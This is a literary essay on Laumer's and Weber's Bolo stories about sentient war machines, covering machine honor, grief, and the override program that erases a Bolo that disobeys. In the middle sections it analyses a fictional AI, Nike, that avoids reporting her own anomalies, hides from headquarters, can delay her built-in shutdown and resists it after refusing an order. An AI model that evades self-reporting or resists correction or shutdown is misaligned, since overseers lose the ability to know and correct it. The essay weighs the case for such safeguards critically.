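# David Weber's Bolo Stories and Keith Laumer's Idea of Machine Honor

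## Laumer's war machines and what Weber inherited

A Bolo is a giant self-aware tank in a series of science fiction stories that the American writer Keith Laumer began in 1960 and other writers have continued. It usually fights with one human commander. Machines and commanders belong to the Dinochrome Brigade, a military unit that values its traditions highly. In most of the stories, they defend the Concordiat, a human interstellar state. Each model has a "Mark" number. The early Marks are heavily automated tanks without minds. The Mark XX is the first self-aware model, and the Mark XXXIII, the last standard model, weighs 32,000 tons.

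Laumer (1925–1993) was a captain in the US Air Force and a diplomat in Burma. The Bolo stories draw on his military service and are mostly serious, while his other long series, about a diplomat called Retief, makes fun of diplomacy. David Weber, a generation younger, is best known for his novels about Honor Harrington, a naval officer in space.

Weber's Bolo writing appeared over ten years. The copyright page of *Bolo!* (2005), which collects the shorter pieces, gives most of the dates. The novella "Miles to Go" and an essay, "A Brief Technical History of the Bolo", came out in 1995 in the anthology *The Triumphant*. "The Traitor" and "A Time to Kill", whose Bolo, Shiva, faces an order to exterminate, followed in *Last Stand* (1997), by Stirling, Weber and colleagues. "With Your Shield" was new in *Bolo!*. The novel *Old Soldiers*, about the officer Maneka Trevor and the Bolo Lazarus, also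 dates from 2005. The essay is mock scholarship supposedly written by Professor Felix Hermes, who holds the "Laumer Chair of Military History" and publishes in the year 4029. *The Best of the Bolos*, a bibliographic entry from Author Wars, records that the contents page of a later anthology identifies him as "alias David Weber".

### Comrades before orders

The first Bolo story, "Combat Unit", appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in November 1960, according to Author Wars' *Combat Unit*. The blogger MPorcius (2019) gives its alternate title as "Dinochrome". The narrator is a Bolo, a Mark XXXI, that finds itself in an armored room and mistakes the mechanical arms unfolding above it for an attack. Its memory banks are dark and its power is low. It tries to file a report with its commander but gets no answer. Though it knows almost nothing about where it is or what has happened,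 it already wishes its Brigade comrades were at its side.

The reader learns what happened gradually, partly from a quarrel that the Bolo overhears through a microphone on the other side of the wall. Three hundred years earlier, an enemy surprised the Brigade in a maintenance depot. The captors stripped the machines of their weapons, cut out their personality centers and used the machines for demolition. Now a researcher has tried to put one of them to military use, after disconnecting what he thought was enough of its mind to leave "a docile slave". The Bolo obeyed his first command, which sent it into the room. When a voice from a loudspeaker tells it to keep still, it notes that the voice is not its Commander's and burns out the line.

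In Laumer's *Combat Unit*, a Bolo opens its personality center, the small store of data on which its identity depends, to find out who it is. There it finds the memory of the Commander's voice and three words: "Loyalty. Obedience. Comradeship." It then finds pride in its function, a fear of oblivion, and the thought that it must not allow itself to be destroyed. Memories of service follow. In one, the Brigade stands on a scarred plain and plays its anthem, the "Ritual Fire Dance", while the Commander awards the Bolo a decoration that it welds to its own turret.

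The other memory is of a battle. The Bolo passes the wreck of a comrade, the fourth it has seen, and finds the mind inside still alive. It calculates that the Brigade's encirclement will fail unless someone reduces the enemy's fire, and asks permission to leave its assigned mission and attack a battery. The Commander agrees. On the way in, it meets radiation that could kill even a mind sealed in its armored survival center. It thinks of the four hulks waiting for rescue and keeps going. It fires its main battery without asking, since there is no time and "The Commander will understand". When heat fuses its treads, it blows them off, grinds forward on bare wheels, and parks over the mouth of a missile tube to block it.

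Back in the present, the captors electrify a metal net around the Bolo, which absorbs the current, recovers its full mind and breaks out. It has already been calling the other machines. Their signals are so faint that it assumes they are thousands of kilometers away, but they are rusting on a ramp 224.9 meters away. Fourteen of the original twenty are there, and all but one answer. The Bolo goes from one to the next, sharing its power: "We rejoice in our meeting, but mourn our silent comrade." It then assumes command, a step it calls unprecedented, confident that the Commander will understand why once they are in touch again.

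Machine honor, as Laumer dramatizes it here, is a Bolo's commitment to its comrades, its unit's traditions and its duty, even where no order or advantage requires it. This Bolo is also extremely obedient, so its honor is easy to mistake for obedience. It rejects its captors' orders because it recognizes only one source of legitimate command. When that source resumes contact, through a stranger with a recorded identification code, the Bolo accepts the code because its programming requires it to, and agrees to hold its position for the 47 years that relief will take to arrive. But it makes its important decisions while nobody with authority is giving it orders, including the decision to look for its comrades, which obedience alone would have given it no reason to do.

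Separating honor from programmed loyalty is harder, because loyalty is part of the Bolo's personality center. But so is the importance of not being destroyed. The two conflict in the battle, and the list doesn't rank them, so the Bolo decides between them when it drives up the slope.

We can't tell from "Combat Unit" whether the Bolo is brave only because it calculates an advantage, since nearly every brave thing it does is also sound tactics. The battery really was threatening the encirclement, and fourteen Bolos are worth more than one, so only the mourning serves no military purpose.

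### Honor against the odds

Laumer separated honor from advantage in "Field Test", which Author Wars' *Field Test* traces to the March 1976 issue of the magazine *Analog*. The Concordiat, here still a western power on Earth, is at war with an eastern People's Republic. Its military leaders have mixed feelings about using a new kind of Bolo. According to *Front Lines and Frontiers*, a column on the science fiction site Reactor, they send it in out of desperation, and the result is better than they expected only because the machine does something none of them foresaw. It attacks against hopeless odds and gives the honor of the regiment as its reason. The column calls this a triumph of "military virtues over common sense".

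The attack succeeds, but the Bolo's honor is not calculation, because the prospect of success is not why it attacks. A skeptic could still call that honor simply good engineering, since an army that wanted to win might well build machines that charge when a sensible opponent expects them to retreat. But the designers' motive can differ from the Bolo's, much as a general may value a regiment's pride because it is useful while the soldiers are proud for other reasons.

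The story also bears on whether Laumer's machines acquire their honor or come with it. A customer review on ThriftBooks identifies the Bolo of "Field Test" as "Denny", the first to use fully self-directing, self-aware circuitry. As the first of its kind, Denny can hardly have learned to care about the regiment over a long career. The Mark XXXI of "Combat Unit" has had a long career, but it misses its comrades while it still cannot access its memories, so its attachment cannot depend on what it remembers.

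The jacket copy of *Bolo!* describes artificial intelligences designed to "selflessly serve and protect humans". Laumer's text also gives weight to what the machine has been through. The Brigade's anthem is a recording in the machines' "morale centers", which somebody must have put there, but the decorations and scars came later, in service. The Bolo is plainly proud of them, since the sight of its own corroded hull stuns it more than the arms that are trying to take it apart. The best reading is probably that a Bolo is built with the attachment and acquires, in service, particular comrades and deeds to be attached to. Human soldiers also get their regimental traditions from other people, so the fact that someone installed the anthem is a weak argument against the Bolo's feeling for it.

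### When the machine is a danger

A machine can be honorable in this sense and still have its facts wrong. In "The Last Command", which came out in *Analog* in January 1967 according to Author Wars' *The Last Command*, construction work wakes a Bolo more than seventy years after a great war. The authorities had deactivated it and buried it deep underground. Its sense of duty is intact, but it is battle-damaged, highly radioactive, and confused. It believes the war is still on, mistakes a nearby city for an enemy fortress, and sets off to do its job.

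The Bolo in "The Last Command" threatens the city because of the same steadfastness that saved the Brigade in "Combat Unit". In both stories a Bolo wakes damaged and alone after decades or centuries and acts on its best understanding of the situation. Both believe they are among enemies, but only the Bolo in "Combat Unit" is right. An old retired soldier may be the only person able to persuade the other to stop, and he has to reach it before it reaches the city. Short SF Reviews' *The Last Command by Keith Laumer* (2022) reports that the editors of the anthology *The World Turned Upside Down* took the story to be about being a veteran and soldiers' sense of duty, though the reviewer read it quite differently. The editors' reading fits the two characters well. Both are left over from a war that everybody else has nearly forgotten, and their shared past gives the soldier a hope of being heard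 that a stranger would not have.

Laumer's *The Night of the Trolls* (1963) had already featured Bolos with no mind to persuade. The narrator wakes from suspended animation under an aerospace base to find that civilization has collapsed and that his wife died decades ago. On the surface, a Mark II still on automatic sentry duty treats him as an intruder because he lacks the electronic pass that would identify him. He drops flat, sets his suit to block his body heat and lets a burning scrap of paper blow away across the concrete, and the Bolo shoots the paper. When a convoy approaches, the machine aims its heavy guns at the vehicles and tries to fire, but the guns only rattle because it is out of ammunition. It tries again with the same result, then closes its gun ports and drives away.

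Local people call this machine the Lesser Troll. An old man recalls that there is also a Great Troll, which arrived "throwing thunderbolts" and killed many men before the local warlord, the Baron, commanded it to guard his gates. The narrator dismisses the folklore: "That's nothing but a Bolo on automatic!" He is right, which makes the Mark II a useful contrast with the Mark XXXI, which has also lost its guns. The later machine inspects itself, is appalled, and goes to look for its friends, while the Mark II keeps guarding a post that nobody needs it to hold and cannot tell that its guns are empty. It is faithful only in the sense that it has done the same thing for a very long time. The magazine's blurb for Laumer's story, in October 1963, described a machine posted to keep enemies out that "had forgotten it had friends".

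One reader of Weber, DD-B (2010), in *Book Note*, remembered Laumer's Bolo stories "dimly, from long ago" as darker than Weber's and less sanguine about giving so much power to autonomous machines. "The Night of the Trolls" fits that memory, but "Combat Unit" does not. We can't tell from either story what Laumer thought about automatic weapons. He wrote both within three years, and a writer can need a monster for one plot and a faithful soldier for the next without contradicting himself. The same caution applies to Weber, whose Bolos come to a variety of ends.

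### What Weber took over

Weber took over Laumer's history as well as his setting. The Bolo of "Miles to Go" is Nike, an experimental Mark XXIII with more freedom of thought than the Brigade permits in its newer models. She puts the chance that headquarters would order her deactivated, if it knew everything about her, at about 91 percent. Looking for a precedent, she recalls the opposition that Doctor Chin and General Bates faced, two centuries before, when they wanted to let Unit DNE show that a self-directed Bolo could work against the People's Republic. These are figures from "Field Test", and DNE is Denny. Laumer's story has become an entry in a later Bolo's memory. Nike, however, has no occasion here to dwell on the charge or the honor of the regiment. She remembers how frightened people were beforehand, and expects them to be frightened of her. (She will later refuse an order, and a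 program built into her for that eventuality will kill her.)

Weber also inherited the voice of Laumer's machines. Laumer's Mark XXXI tells its story in the first person and the present tense, and gives exact measurements: its examination of the room takes .8 seconds, and 98.92% of its memory banks are intact. Weber's Nike does the same, calculating to three decimal places the chance that headquarters could copy her design. She can't be this precise about her commander, because she can't build a reliable model of his thoughts or tell whether his feelings for her have clouded his judgment.

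Weber kept the danger too, and gave it a technical cause. In the third chapter of "Miles to Go" (Baen Books edition), inhibitory software keeps older Bolos from being fully awake outside combat, so a failing machine that wakes by itself knows only how to fight. This could also explain the Bolo in Laumer's "The Last Command" fairly well.

Weber has said little about why he wrote these stories, and what he has said is practical. In his *Introduction* to the Baen Books collection *Worlds of Weber*, he explains that "The Traitor" and "Miles to Go" came from invitations to contribute to the publisher's Bolo anthologies, and that he enjoyed writing everything in the volume. In a 2009 interview with Kenneth Mark Hoover, he named Laumer in a long list of influences, after Robert Heinlein and "Doc" Smith, but did not discuss the Bolos. He did say that anyone who writes military fiction has a responsibility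 to write about "its costs and its ugliness", and he was scornful of stories in which only bad people die. These remarks are about how to write war, so it would be rash to infer from them whether he thinks machines can have honor. They do fit the dedication in Weber's collection to his wife Sharon, "Who still cries whenever she thinks about Lance", the Bolo in "The Traitor".

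## Obedience and conscience: Nike and the override program

In "Miles to Go", the Dinochrome Brigade protects itself from its own Bolos by limiting how much of their minds they can use and by installing a program that kills any Bolo that disobeys. Nike, the experimental Bolo at the center of the story, has escaped most of the limits but still carries the program.

### The safeguards

Weber explains the limits in the third chapter of the Baen Books edition, while Captain Paul Merrit is traveling to take command of Nike. The first self-aware Bolos had fairly "bloodthirsty" personalities because the technology was crude. Their builders also shared the old human fear that creations will turn on their makers, which the narration calls "the Frankenstein Complex", Isaac Asimov's term. So they divided the Bolo's mind into separate subsystems that joined fully only in Battle Reflex Mode, the combat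 state. The rest of the time, inhibitory software and hardwired cutouts kept the machine from using its full abilities.

These Bolos thought as fast as anything in the known galaxy during a battle. Outside battle, a Bolo had "the initiative of a rock", took its orders literally and depended on people for direction. Even at normal alert, it had only a fraction of its full intelligence. Critics complained from the beginning that this wasted much of a Bolo's ability, but safety took priority.

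The software meant to stop Bolos from running amok made it more likely that a senile one would. A Bolo could act independently only in Battle Reflex Mode, so fighting was the one thing it knew how to do without instructions. In a very old machine, a failing system or a corrupted command file could switch that mode on. Older models were also bad at telling an unauthorized visitor from a hostile one, so someone looking for salvage could set one off.

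This had not happened often, but the Brigade considered even one case too many. It spent decades hunting down abandoned Bolos, from the Mark XX to the Mark XXIII, and burning out their command centers, because refitting them with safer minds would have cost too much. The people who did this hated it, and it always feels like murder to Merrit.

The Total Systems Override Program, which the Brigade's officers call the Omega Worm, deals with a different danger. As Merrit and Nike discuss in the sixth chapter of the Baen Books text, every self-aware Bolo since the first has carried it. If a Bolo disobeys a direct order from its properly identified commander, the program crashes every working file in the machine's memory. The refusal triggers the program without any human action, and the Bolo cannot prevent it.

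The override is little help against an abandoned Bolo. Its commander may have been dead for decades, so nobody is giving it orders to disobey. This is presumably why the Brigade had to send people out to burn the old command centers by hand.

### A Bolo that nobody remembered

Nike could easily have been one of the machines they burned. She arrived at a jungle depot on the farming planet Santa Cruz nearly eighty years ago, and her first commander, Major Marina Stavrakas, died and left her on Stand-By. Merrit expects an ordinary, very old Mark XXIII, which might well kill him if it failed to recognize his aircraft.

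His skimmer has a military transponder, but it sends no authorization codes. Nike traces the transponder to an officer who would now be 124 years old and concludes that the pilot must be someone else, who may have stolen the skimmer. Her Battle Center comes to life. An older Bolo might have fired at this point. Nike works out that the skimmer can't hurt her, decides that deadly force is unnecessary, and looks at the visitor through the depot's cameras. His uniform is slightly wrong, but she assumes the design has changed in eighty years. She lets him cut his way through the creepers and come in.

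She then aims a power rifle between his eyes and politely asks who he is. When he offers her an update to her personnel files, she has him load it at a secondary terminal to keep unverified data out of the main computer. She hopes that he will appreciate her caution, much as Laumer's Mark XXXI trusted that its Commander would understand. Once he gives the right phrase, "Leonidas", she accepts him as her commander.

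Merrit is astonished, because a Mark XXIII should either have obliterated him or waited passively for him to activate it. Nike is safer to approach than a standard Bolo because more of her mind is available to her, and she handles the encounter by thinking. This is only one incident, and an easy one because her visitor is no threat, but it is the situation the Brigade's burning parties existed to prevent.

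The explanation comes in the fourth chapter of the Baen Books edition, when Merrit paces out Nike's hull and finds it about eleven meters too long. It is the hull of a prototype with a second decision-making center, which gives Nike more freedom of judgment. Stavrakas had led the research project behind the prototype. Then a war with an alien species, the Quern, wrecked the sector's headquarters and most of the project's records, and the Brigade lost track of both Stavrakas and Nike. Stavrakas went on improving Nike for about thirty years without oversight.

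As a result, Nike has much looser inhibitory software than any Bolo in service and is awake all the time. She also fights better. In a simulation, Merrit attacks her with the depot's entire computing capacity and far better reconnaissance than he allows her, and she destroys his force. Less than two years earlier, the same tactic had easily beaten a Mark XXV, the newest model. Nike estimates that a Bolo with her circuitry would be at least 30 percent more efficient than the current ones. But she has only about 43 percent of the latest version's backup systems, so battle damage is more likely to make her mind fail, which would give headquarters a real reason to worry about her if it knew.

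When Merrit finds out what Nike is, he decides to keep her as "our little secret", because specialists would take her away from him and might take her apart.

### Nike's duty to report herself

The secret troubles Nike more than it troubles Merrit. After four months she has read the technical data on newer Bolos and knows that her mind is far outside what the Brigade accepts. She puts the chance that headquarters could copy Stavrakas's work at nearly 97 percent, and the chance that it knows this at about 84 percent. She calculates from these figures an almost 79 percent chance that it deliberately chose not to build Bolos like her. This leads her to estimate a 91 percent chance that it would have her deactivated, with a margin of error of less than four points.

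A Bolo that detects anomalies in its own systems must inform higher authority, and part of its programming enforces that duty. Nike finds two reasons why the duty doesn't apply to her. Her immediate commander already knows, and although her design is unusual, everything in it works as Stavrakas intended, so strictly speaking she has no malfunction to report. The programming that would compel her to speak therefore never engages. She isn't proud of this reasoning and concludes that she has become what Merrit calls a "rules lawyer".

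Nike has broken no rule here, and a program that checks her compliance would find nothing wrong. But the rule exists so that headquarters will hear about strange Bolos, and it has heard nothing about Nike, who is very strange. She also has an obvious interest in concluding that she need not report herself. Anyone who distrusts intelligent weapons could cite this passage and argue that the Brigade should fear a machine that can talk itself out of reporting its own defects.

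Nike's conduct is better than that suggests. She has tried to raise the matter with Merrit, who insists on first compiling a log of her performance to show headquarters that she is safe. She also suspects that a Mark XXV would never have her doubts, and that this may be why headquarters keeps minds like hers out of its Bolos. She asks whether she should go on preserving her own existence, and she doesn't know. She would be unlikely to treat her own doubts as evidence that headquarters is right if she were only looking for an excuse to survive.

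### The case for erasing a disobedient Bolo

Merrit tells Nike early on that the "desk-jockeys" worry about Bolos that become too human. She asks whether they fear what such a Bolo might do or what it might refuse to do. Merrit answers, more seriously than before, that they probably fear it would ask questions like hers.

The argument for the override can be put in three steps:

1. A rogue Bolo would be a catastrophe.
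2. A Bolo that refuses an order from its identified commander is going rogue.
3. Refusal should therefore trigger erasure.

Nobody in "Miles to Go" disputes that a rogue Bolo would be a catastrophe. Merrit measures the power of Nike's main guns in megatons, and Nike herself says that an irrational machine with that much power would be far too dangerous to its friends.

The Brigade bases its view that refusal means madness on the Bolos' service record. According to Merrit, no undamaged Bolo in proper repair has ever violated orders, and the few accidents have all involved damage or poor maintenance. If that is the whole record, a Bolo that refuses an order is very probably faulty. Nike agrees, reflecting alone after the conversation that she cannot conceive of a Bolo in proper repair rejecting a direct order.

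But the record comes almost entirely from Bolos that were barely capable of refusing an order for a good reason. Most early Bolos spent their time half asleep, and even the Mark XXV is fully awake only in battle. Their obedience is little evidence of what a Bolo with Nike's judgment would do, or of what her refusal would mean.

Weber's wording also distinguishes between two kinds of order. Merrit reflects that no Bolo has ever disobeyed a *legal* order, while the Omega Worm responds to disobedience of any *identified commander*. A person can be identified as a commander by knowing a phrase. Merrit knows Nike's phrase, "Leonidas," only because part of an old dispatch survived the Quern raid on headquarters. His knowing it is good evidence that he has access to the Brigade's files, but not that he is loyal. Merrit is loyal, but the phrase would have worked just as well for someone who wasn't.

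He also tells Nike that, with her extra processing capacity, she could probably hold off the Omega Worm for a while. She computes that she could delay it for at least forty minutes and perhaps an hour, and asks whether this makes her too great a risk. He says it depends on how likely she is to disobey. Nike replies that she is a unit of the Dinochrome Brigade and would never act against its honor. Merrit takes this as reassurance, as she clearly intends, but the question was whether she would obey, and she has promised only to be honorable. Laumer's Bolos stayed committed to honor even when nobody was giving them orders, and Nike will have to keep that commitment in defiance of an order.

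The officer Nike finally refuses has authority over her but is a traitor. The override tests only whether he is her identified commander and whether she has disobeyed, so it cannot account for his treason, and it begins to erase her. Because Stavrakas gave her the means to resist it, she has time to act on her reason for refusing and fight for Santa Cruz before the Omega Worm kills her. An ordinary Bolo that refused the same officer for the same reason would not have had that time, so its refusal would have removed the planet's main defender just when the traitor wanted it gone.

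After the battle at Santa Cruz, a review of how Nike fought convinces the Brigade that a fully autonomous Bolo can be both capable and reliable, and it removes the limits on awareness from later models. Merrit had wanted a performance log that would save Nike from deactivation. The battle provides a better one, but too late to save her. The Brigade also revises the conditions under which the Omega Worm runs, though later Bolos still carry the program. It still believes that a rogue Bolo would be a catastrophe, but it no longer treats every refusal as proof that a Bolo has gone rogue.

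### Lance and the danger of an honest mistake

Two years later, Weber's "The Traitor" depicted a Bolo that the Brigade would be right to fear. Lance is a Mark XXV, and Merrit believes that generation's many backup systems have made irrational behavior virtually impossible. But damage has left Lance unable to tell friend from enemy, and it attacks another Bolo.

Lance's case strongly supports the claim that a rogue Bolo would be a catastrophe. It also counts against Merrit's confidence in the newer machines, since Lance had the backups that Nike lacks and they did not save him. Readers of "Miles to Go" who thought the Brigade's caution was mere prejudice have reason to reconsider.

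"The Traitor" gives much less support to the idea that disobedience is what to watch for. Lance's perception is faulty, much like that of the Bolo in Laumer's "The Last Command" that took a friendly city for an enemy fortress. If the title refers to Lance, it is harsh, because Lance attacks a comrade it can no longer recognize. The word "traitor" better fits the officer in "Miles to Go". The override is poorly suited to this kind of failure, since a program triggered when a Bolo defies its commander can miss a Bolo that mistakes its comrades for the enemy.

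The override kills Nike, who is sane, but does not stop the damaged Lance from attacking a comrade. These cases show that disobedience and madness are different and that a test for one is an unreliable test for the other, though two invented cases can't show how often either error would occur.

### Does Weber make it too easy?

An obvious objection is that Weber has arranged the case in Nike's favor by making her officer plainly corrupt and her plainly right. Readers know she is right because they spend much of the story inside her head, an advantage headquarters doesn't have. From outside, a Bolo that has correctly identified a traitor looks much like one whose damaged circuit has wrongly convinced it that its commander is a traitor. Lance would presumably be as sure of its reasons as Nike is of hers, so the Brigade can't let Bolos refuse orders whenever they feel certain.

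In Weber's defense, he gives a good part of the case for the safeguards to Nike, the machine they will kill, when he could have left it to fools and cowards. She calls the Brigade's caution "a wise precaution" when discussing the inhibitory software that remains in the Mark XXV, before Merrit has mentioned the Omega Worm. She takes the news of the Worm in much the same spirit. Her first concern is whether her ability to delay it endangers anyone, and later that night she feels uneasy that she is less well protected against going wrong than newer Bolos are.

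This makes the story fairer but doesn't quite answer the objection. Nike approves of the safeguards before she has any reason to refuse an order, and her builders wanted safe machines, so her approval may only show that they succeeded.

A better reply is that a refusal is stronger evidence of a fault in some machines than in others. When a Mark XX with a crude mind and little judgment refused an order, a fault was by far the most likely explanation, and erasing that mind made sense. The Brigade later added backups, which made faults rarer, and better judgment, which let a Bolo refuse for a good reason. Both changes made a refusal weaker evidence of a fault. Yet until Nike's death the Brigade kept a rule it had written for the first self-aware Bolos, even though many of its own people, including Merrit, already doubted that the program was necessary.

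The hour that Nike could hold out suggests a compromise in which a refusal would start a timed delay, so that somebody could find out whether the machine or the officer was at fault. But an hour is also long enough for a Bolo in Lance's condition to destroy a city. How long the delay should be, or whether there should be one at all, depends on how many refusing Bolos are like Nike and how many are like Lance, which neither story settles.

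The objection is partly right, because a traitor is the easiest kind of commander to disobey. He has forfeited his authority, so Nike can refuse him and still be loyal to the Brigade and the Concordiat. She never has to decide whether to obey an order that is both authentic and monstrous, a choice Weber later gave Shiva in "A Time to Kill".

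## Grief between Bolos and their commanders

The Dinochrome Brigade has a program for Bolos that disobey and a manual that warns officers against growing too fond of their Bolos. In the sixth chapter of "Miles to Go" (the Baen Books edition), Weber says that every field officer can recite the manual's warnings against over-identification: a Bolo has awareness and a personality, but it is a machine built to fight and die against humanity's enemies, and its commander must ultimately regard it as expendable. Weber adds that the Bolos know this and that only their human partners tend to forget it.

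The doctrine makes some military sense, because an officer who can't bear to lose a Bolo may hold it back when it is needed to protect people. But the Brigade also pairs one person with one talking machine, sometimes for years, and relies on the two to understand each other well enough to fight together. If the Bolo dies, the Brigade asks its commander to treat the death as a loss of equipment.

### Merrit's court-martial

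Before he met Nike, Paul Merrit struck General Pfelter on a planet called Sandlot because Pfelter would not change an order for an attack that Merrit considered badly planned. The Brigade's psychologists diagnosed Operator Identification Syndrome, an excessive attachment to a Bolo, and wanted him off active duty. At his trial, his counsel argued that his objections to the plan were sound and that six years of continuous combat had temporarily impaired his judgment. The court accepted this and kept him in service. The Brigade also censured Pfelter, whose deployment had led to the needless loss of five of its Mark XXVs. Nike has read the full record of the trial, though she doesn't think Merrit realizes it.

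Nike thinks both sides had a point. The plan was bad, but Merrit did not hit General Pfelter until Pfelter gave Merrit's own Bolo the lead. She puts the chance that Merrit has the syndrome at more than 92 percent, and concludes that the destruction of "his friend" drove him to violence. Her account leaves it unclear whether the Bolo had already been destroyed when he struck Pfelter or whether he only knew that it would be.

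The timing is good evidence that Merrit was attached to his Bolo. He was right about the attack, though, so it doesn't show that the attachment misled him. Caring about one of the machines may have made him look harder at the plan. But an officer who assaults a general can do little more to change the plan, so the doctrine makes some sense. Merrit still has violent nightmares, which Nike overhears through the depot's microphones.

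Nike then asks whether she is experiencing Operator Identification from the Bolo's side, which the manual doesn't cover because its warning is only for humans. She suspects that Merrit is hiding her from headquarters for her own sake, and she notices that she is "ceasing to care" about his reasons. She wants him to do what he thinks is right and can live with afterward, and she wants this for him personally, whether or not he is her commander.

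The next scene gives some idea of the attachment. After a simulated battle, she recites a couplet and Merrit has to name the poet. He correctly names Shakespeare and asks for a Robert Frost poem as his prize. She gives him "Stopping by Woods on a Snowy Evening", the source of the story's title.

Nike had already lost one commander, Marina Stavrakas. Stavrakas told Nike about her own failing heart, because Nike "tends to worry" and Stavrakas made a habit of being honest with her. But she also secretly recorded a message asking her successor to take care of "my child". Nike learns of it only when Merrit plays it. Nike speaks softly about Stavrakas but doesn't describe any mourning. She does report that having a commander again gives her more than the relief a Bolo ought to feel. She spends about twenty seconds, a long time for a Bolo, trying to define the rest, and gives up.

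### The loss of Benjy

"With Your Shield" concerns a commander who outlives her Bolo. Early in the Baen text of *Old Soldiers*, Weber retells the story's battle, on the planet Chartres, as Maneka Trevor's memory. She was then a lieutenant in the 39th Battalion, a reserve unit that trained new officers on Bolos too old for the front. The Melconian Empire had landed an infantry corps and a brigade of war machines on Chartres, and even a modern battalion would have faced heavy odds against them.

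Maneka's Bolo, Benjy, had served for 126 years, and her colonel had put her in Benjy's care as much as he had put Benjy in hers. As the battalion advances, the enemy's warships move closer so that their energy weapons will hit at the same moment as thousands of cruise missiles. Benjy points out that the enemy has mistimed the approach, and that the ships will be in the Bolos' range about sixteen seconds before the missiles arrive. Maneka sees the opening, which makes him proud of her, and the battalion destroys every ship.

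The missiles come anyway. Four lighter reconnaissance Bolos in front make themselves easier to detect, drawing the missiles away from the others, and all four die. Soon afterward another Bolo, nicknamed Lazy, stops in flames, and Maneka realizes that his commander, Lieutenant Takahashi, can't have survived. She has "no time to mourn them". Only six Bolos are left when Benjy and an enemy machine fire at each other at the same moment. The enemy's shot breaches Benjy's hull, and he slams an armored shell over Maneka's couch.

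Maneka is unconscious for the rest of the battle. Benjy fights on alone and dies, and the battle saves two billion people. She knows what he did only from reconnaissance drones' recordings.

Benjy acted in full accordance with the manual when he sacrificed himself to protect Maneka. She finds it very hard to forgive either him or herself, and thinks that he "condemned her to survive his death". The story's title recalls the Spartan mother who told her son to come home with his shield or on it. If Benjy was Maneka's shield, she came home without it, which Spartans considered a disgrace.

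### A new Bolo

In *Old Soldiers*, Weber assigns Maneka, the battalion's only surviving commander, to Lazy, its only surviving Bolo. Technicians have repaired Lazy, who is now called Lazarus. A rear admiral tells Maneka that the Concordiat is losing and that even the optimists put its chance of victory below 40 percent. Operation Seed Corn will send colonists far beyond explored space so that some humans survive if Plan Ragnarok fails to win the war. The expedition can have only what the front can spare, which includes Maneka and the obsolete Lazarus.

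Alternative Worlds notes that in *Old Soldiers*, Lazarus's presence makes her guilt worse. He is the one Bolo that "dared to survive when Benjy had not". He is also one of several replacements she doesn't trust, along with the hand and eye her doctors have regrown. She fears losing the hand again, and colors still look slightly wrong through the eye, though the doctors assure her it works perfectly.

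Lazarus is more matter-of-fact about being a replacement and does not seem offended by the Brigade's reasons for repairing him. He computes that it probably did so because repair was 28 percent faster and 42 percent cheaper than building a new Bolo, and he quotes one of the technicians as saying, "Some Bolo is better than no Bolo."

Lazarus is less detached about Takahashi. When the expedition's naval escort detects an enemy squadron, Lazarus takes control of the ship carrying him. Its computer takes about six seconds to hand over, and during that time he "once again" regrets Takahashi's death. They had served together for more than 22 months, and Takahashi had become his friend. He doesn't know Maneka nearly as well. Benjy had spoken highly of her to Lazarus, who shares that opinion but senses that she is guarding a secret.

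The Bolo also runs a full check of his weapons and sensors, which regulations don't require, and notes a sensation that a human would call "anxiety". He blames the repairs. His upgraded mind is closer to human intuition than his original programming could handle, and he thinks the new emotional layers have joined the old ones imperfectly. Uncertainty disturbs him because a Bolo isn't supposed to feel it.

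### Why Maneka refuses the link

The upgrade also gave Lazarus a neural interface, which joins a commander's mind to the Bolo's through a headset. He estimates that his improvements add more than a third to his combat capabilities, but he can't get their full value unless Maneka links with him. She has allowed only an exchange of surface thoughts. When he suggests activating the interface, she says there will be time if the enemy appears. When the enemy does appear, he has to ask again, and she is ashamed because it was her job to think of it.

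When she finally puts on the headset, her memory of Chartres passes through both of them in 2.72 seconds. Lazarus wishes his makers had given him "the ability to weep". He now understands that she was hiding her fear of reliving Benjy's death and of letting him see her grief and guilt. She also feared that Lazarus hated her for not being Takahashi, just as she couldn't help hating him for not being Benjy. He recognizes her survivor's guilt, which the Brigade knows well, and realizes that he has it too.

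Maneka is angry at first that an artificial mind can cope so easily. Then she feels enough of his pain to see that he copes out of duty and that his circuits do not protect him. She also discovers that he is grieving for Benjy, whom he had known for more than a century. Telling her this in words would have been less convincing, because she would have wondered whether he was only being kind.

The link settles within minutes what months of ordinary service had not. Weber arguably takes a shortcut here, since human soldiers have to reconcile without access to each other's minds. But he puts the new partnership to use almost at once. The escort destroys the main enemy force but is wiped out, and three more warships close in on the unarmed convoy. Lazarus and Maneka can probably destroy the nearer two before they hit anything. That would almost certainly scare off the third, which could then return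 to destroy the convoy with missiles. The linked pair put the chance of losing every ship in that case at nearly 89 percent.

If they wait for the expedition's other Bolo, Mickey, to reach the third warship, the enemy will probably destroy three transports first, but the colony's chance of long-term survival will be just over 80 percent. They wait. More than seven thousand people die on one transport, the second is destroyed, and the third, the hospital ship *Kuan Yin*, is wrecked. The Bolos then destroy the attackers.

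Lazarus's sensors later help the convoy find the *Kuan Yin*, where about 35 percent of those aboard are still alive, including the civilian governor's daughter. Maneka doesn't tell the governor that she held her fire. The two Bolos know, but no other human on the expedition does. Lazarus tells her that he is proud of her, and says of the earlier moment when their minds first joined, "This warrior may doubt herself; I no longer can."

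Maneka has reason to be wary of so much understanding, because a technician warned her that people can become addicted to the link. She now limits her use of it and spends time on the bridge with the ship's crew, who need to know her if they are going to follow her orders.

An unarmed Melconian transport carrying a brigade of troops has followed the convoy. The humans settle on a planet called Indrani, the first name of the commodore who died leading the escort. According to military-history.us' *Book Review*, the Melconians then attack the colony, which survives with Maneka and Lazarus leading its defense.

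### What counts as grief in a Bolo

A grieving Bolo might report a feeling, behave differently, or fight less well, and any of these could happen without the others. Weber writes much more about Bolos reporting grief than about grief changing how they behave or how well they fight.

Lazarus plainly reports regret, guilt and pain. A machine built to talk like a soldier might do so whether or not it felt anything, so Weber gives Lazarus a witness within the story. Maneka resents him and would rather believe he feels little, but through the link she finds pain as great as her own. Nike has no such witness, so a skeptic can more easily explain away her reports.

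Lazarus's behavior has changed much less than Maneka's. The best example of a change is his unnecessary systems check, and he traces the anxiety behind it to his repairs. He could be wrong about the cause, since the repairs and Takahashi's death both date from Chartres and the scene gives no way to separate their effects. He does not avoid Maneka or hesitate over an order, whereas she keeps touching the headset and taking her hand away.

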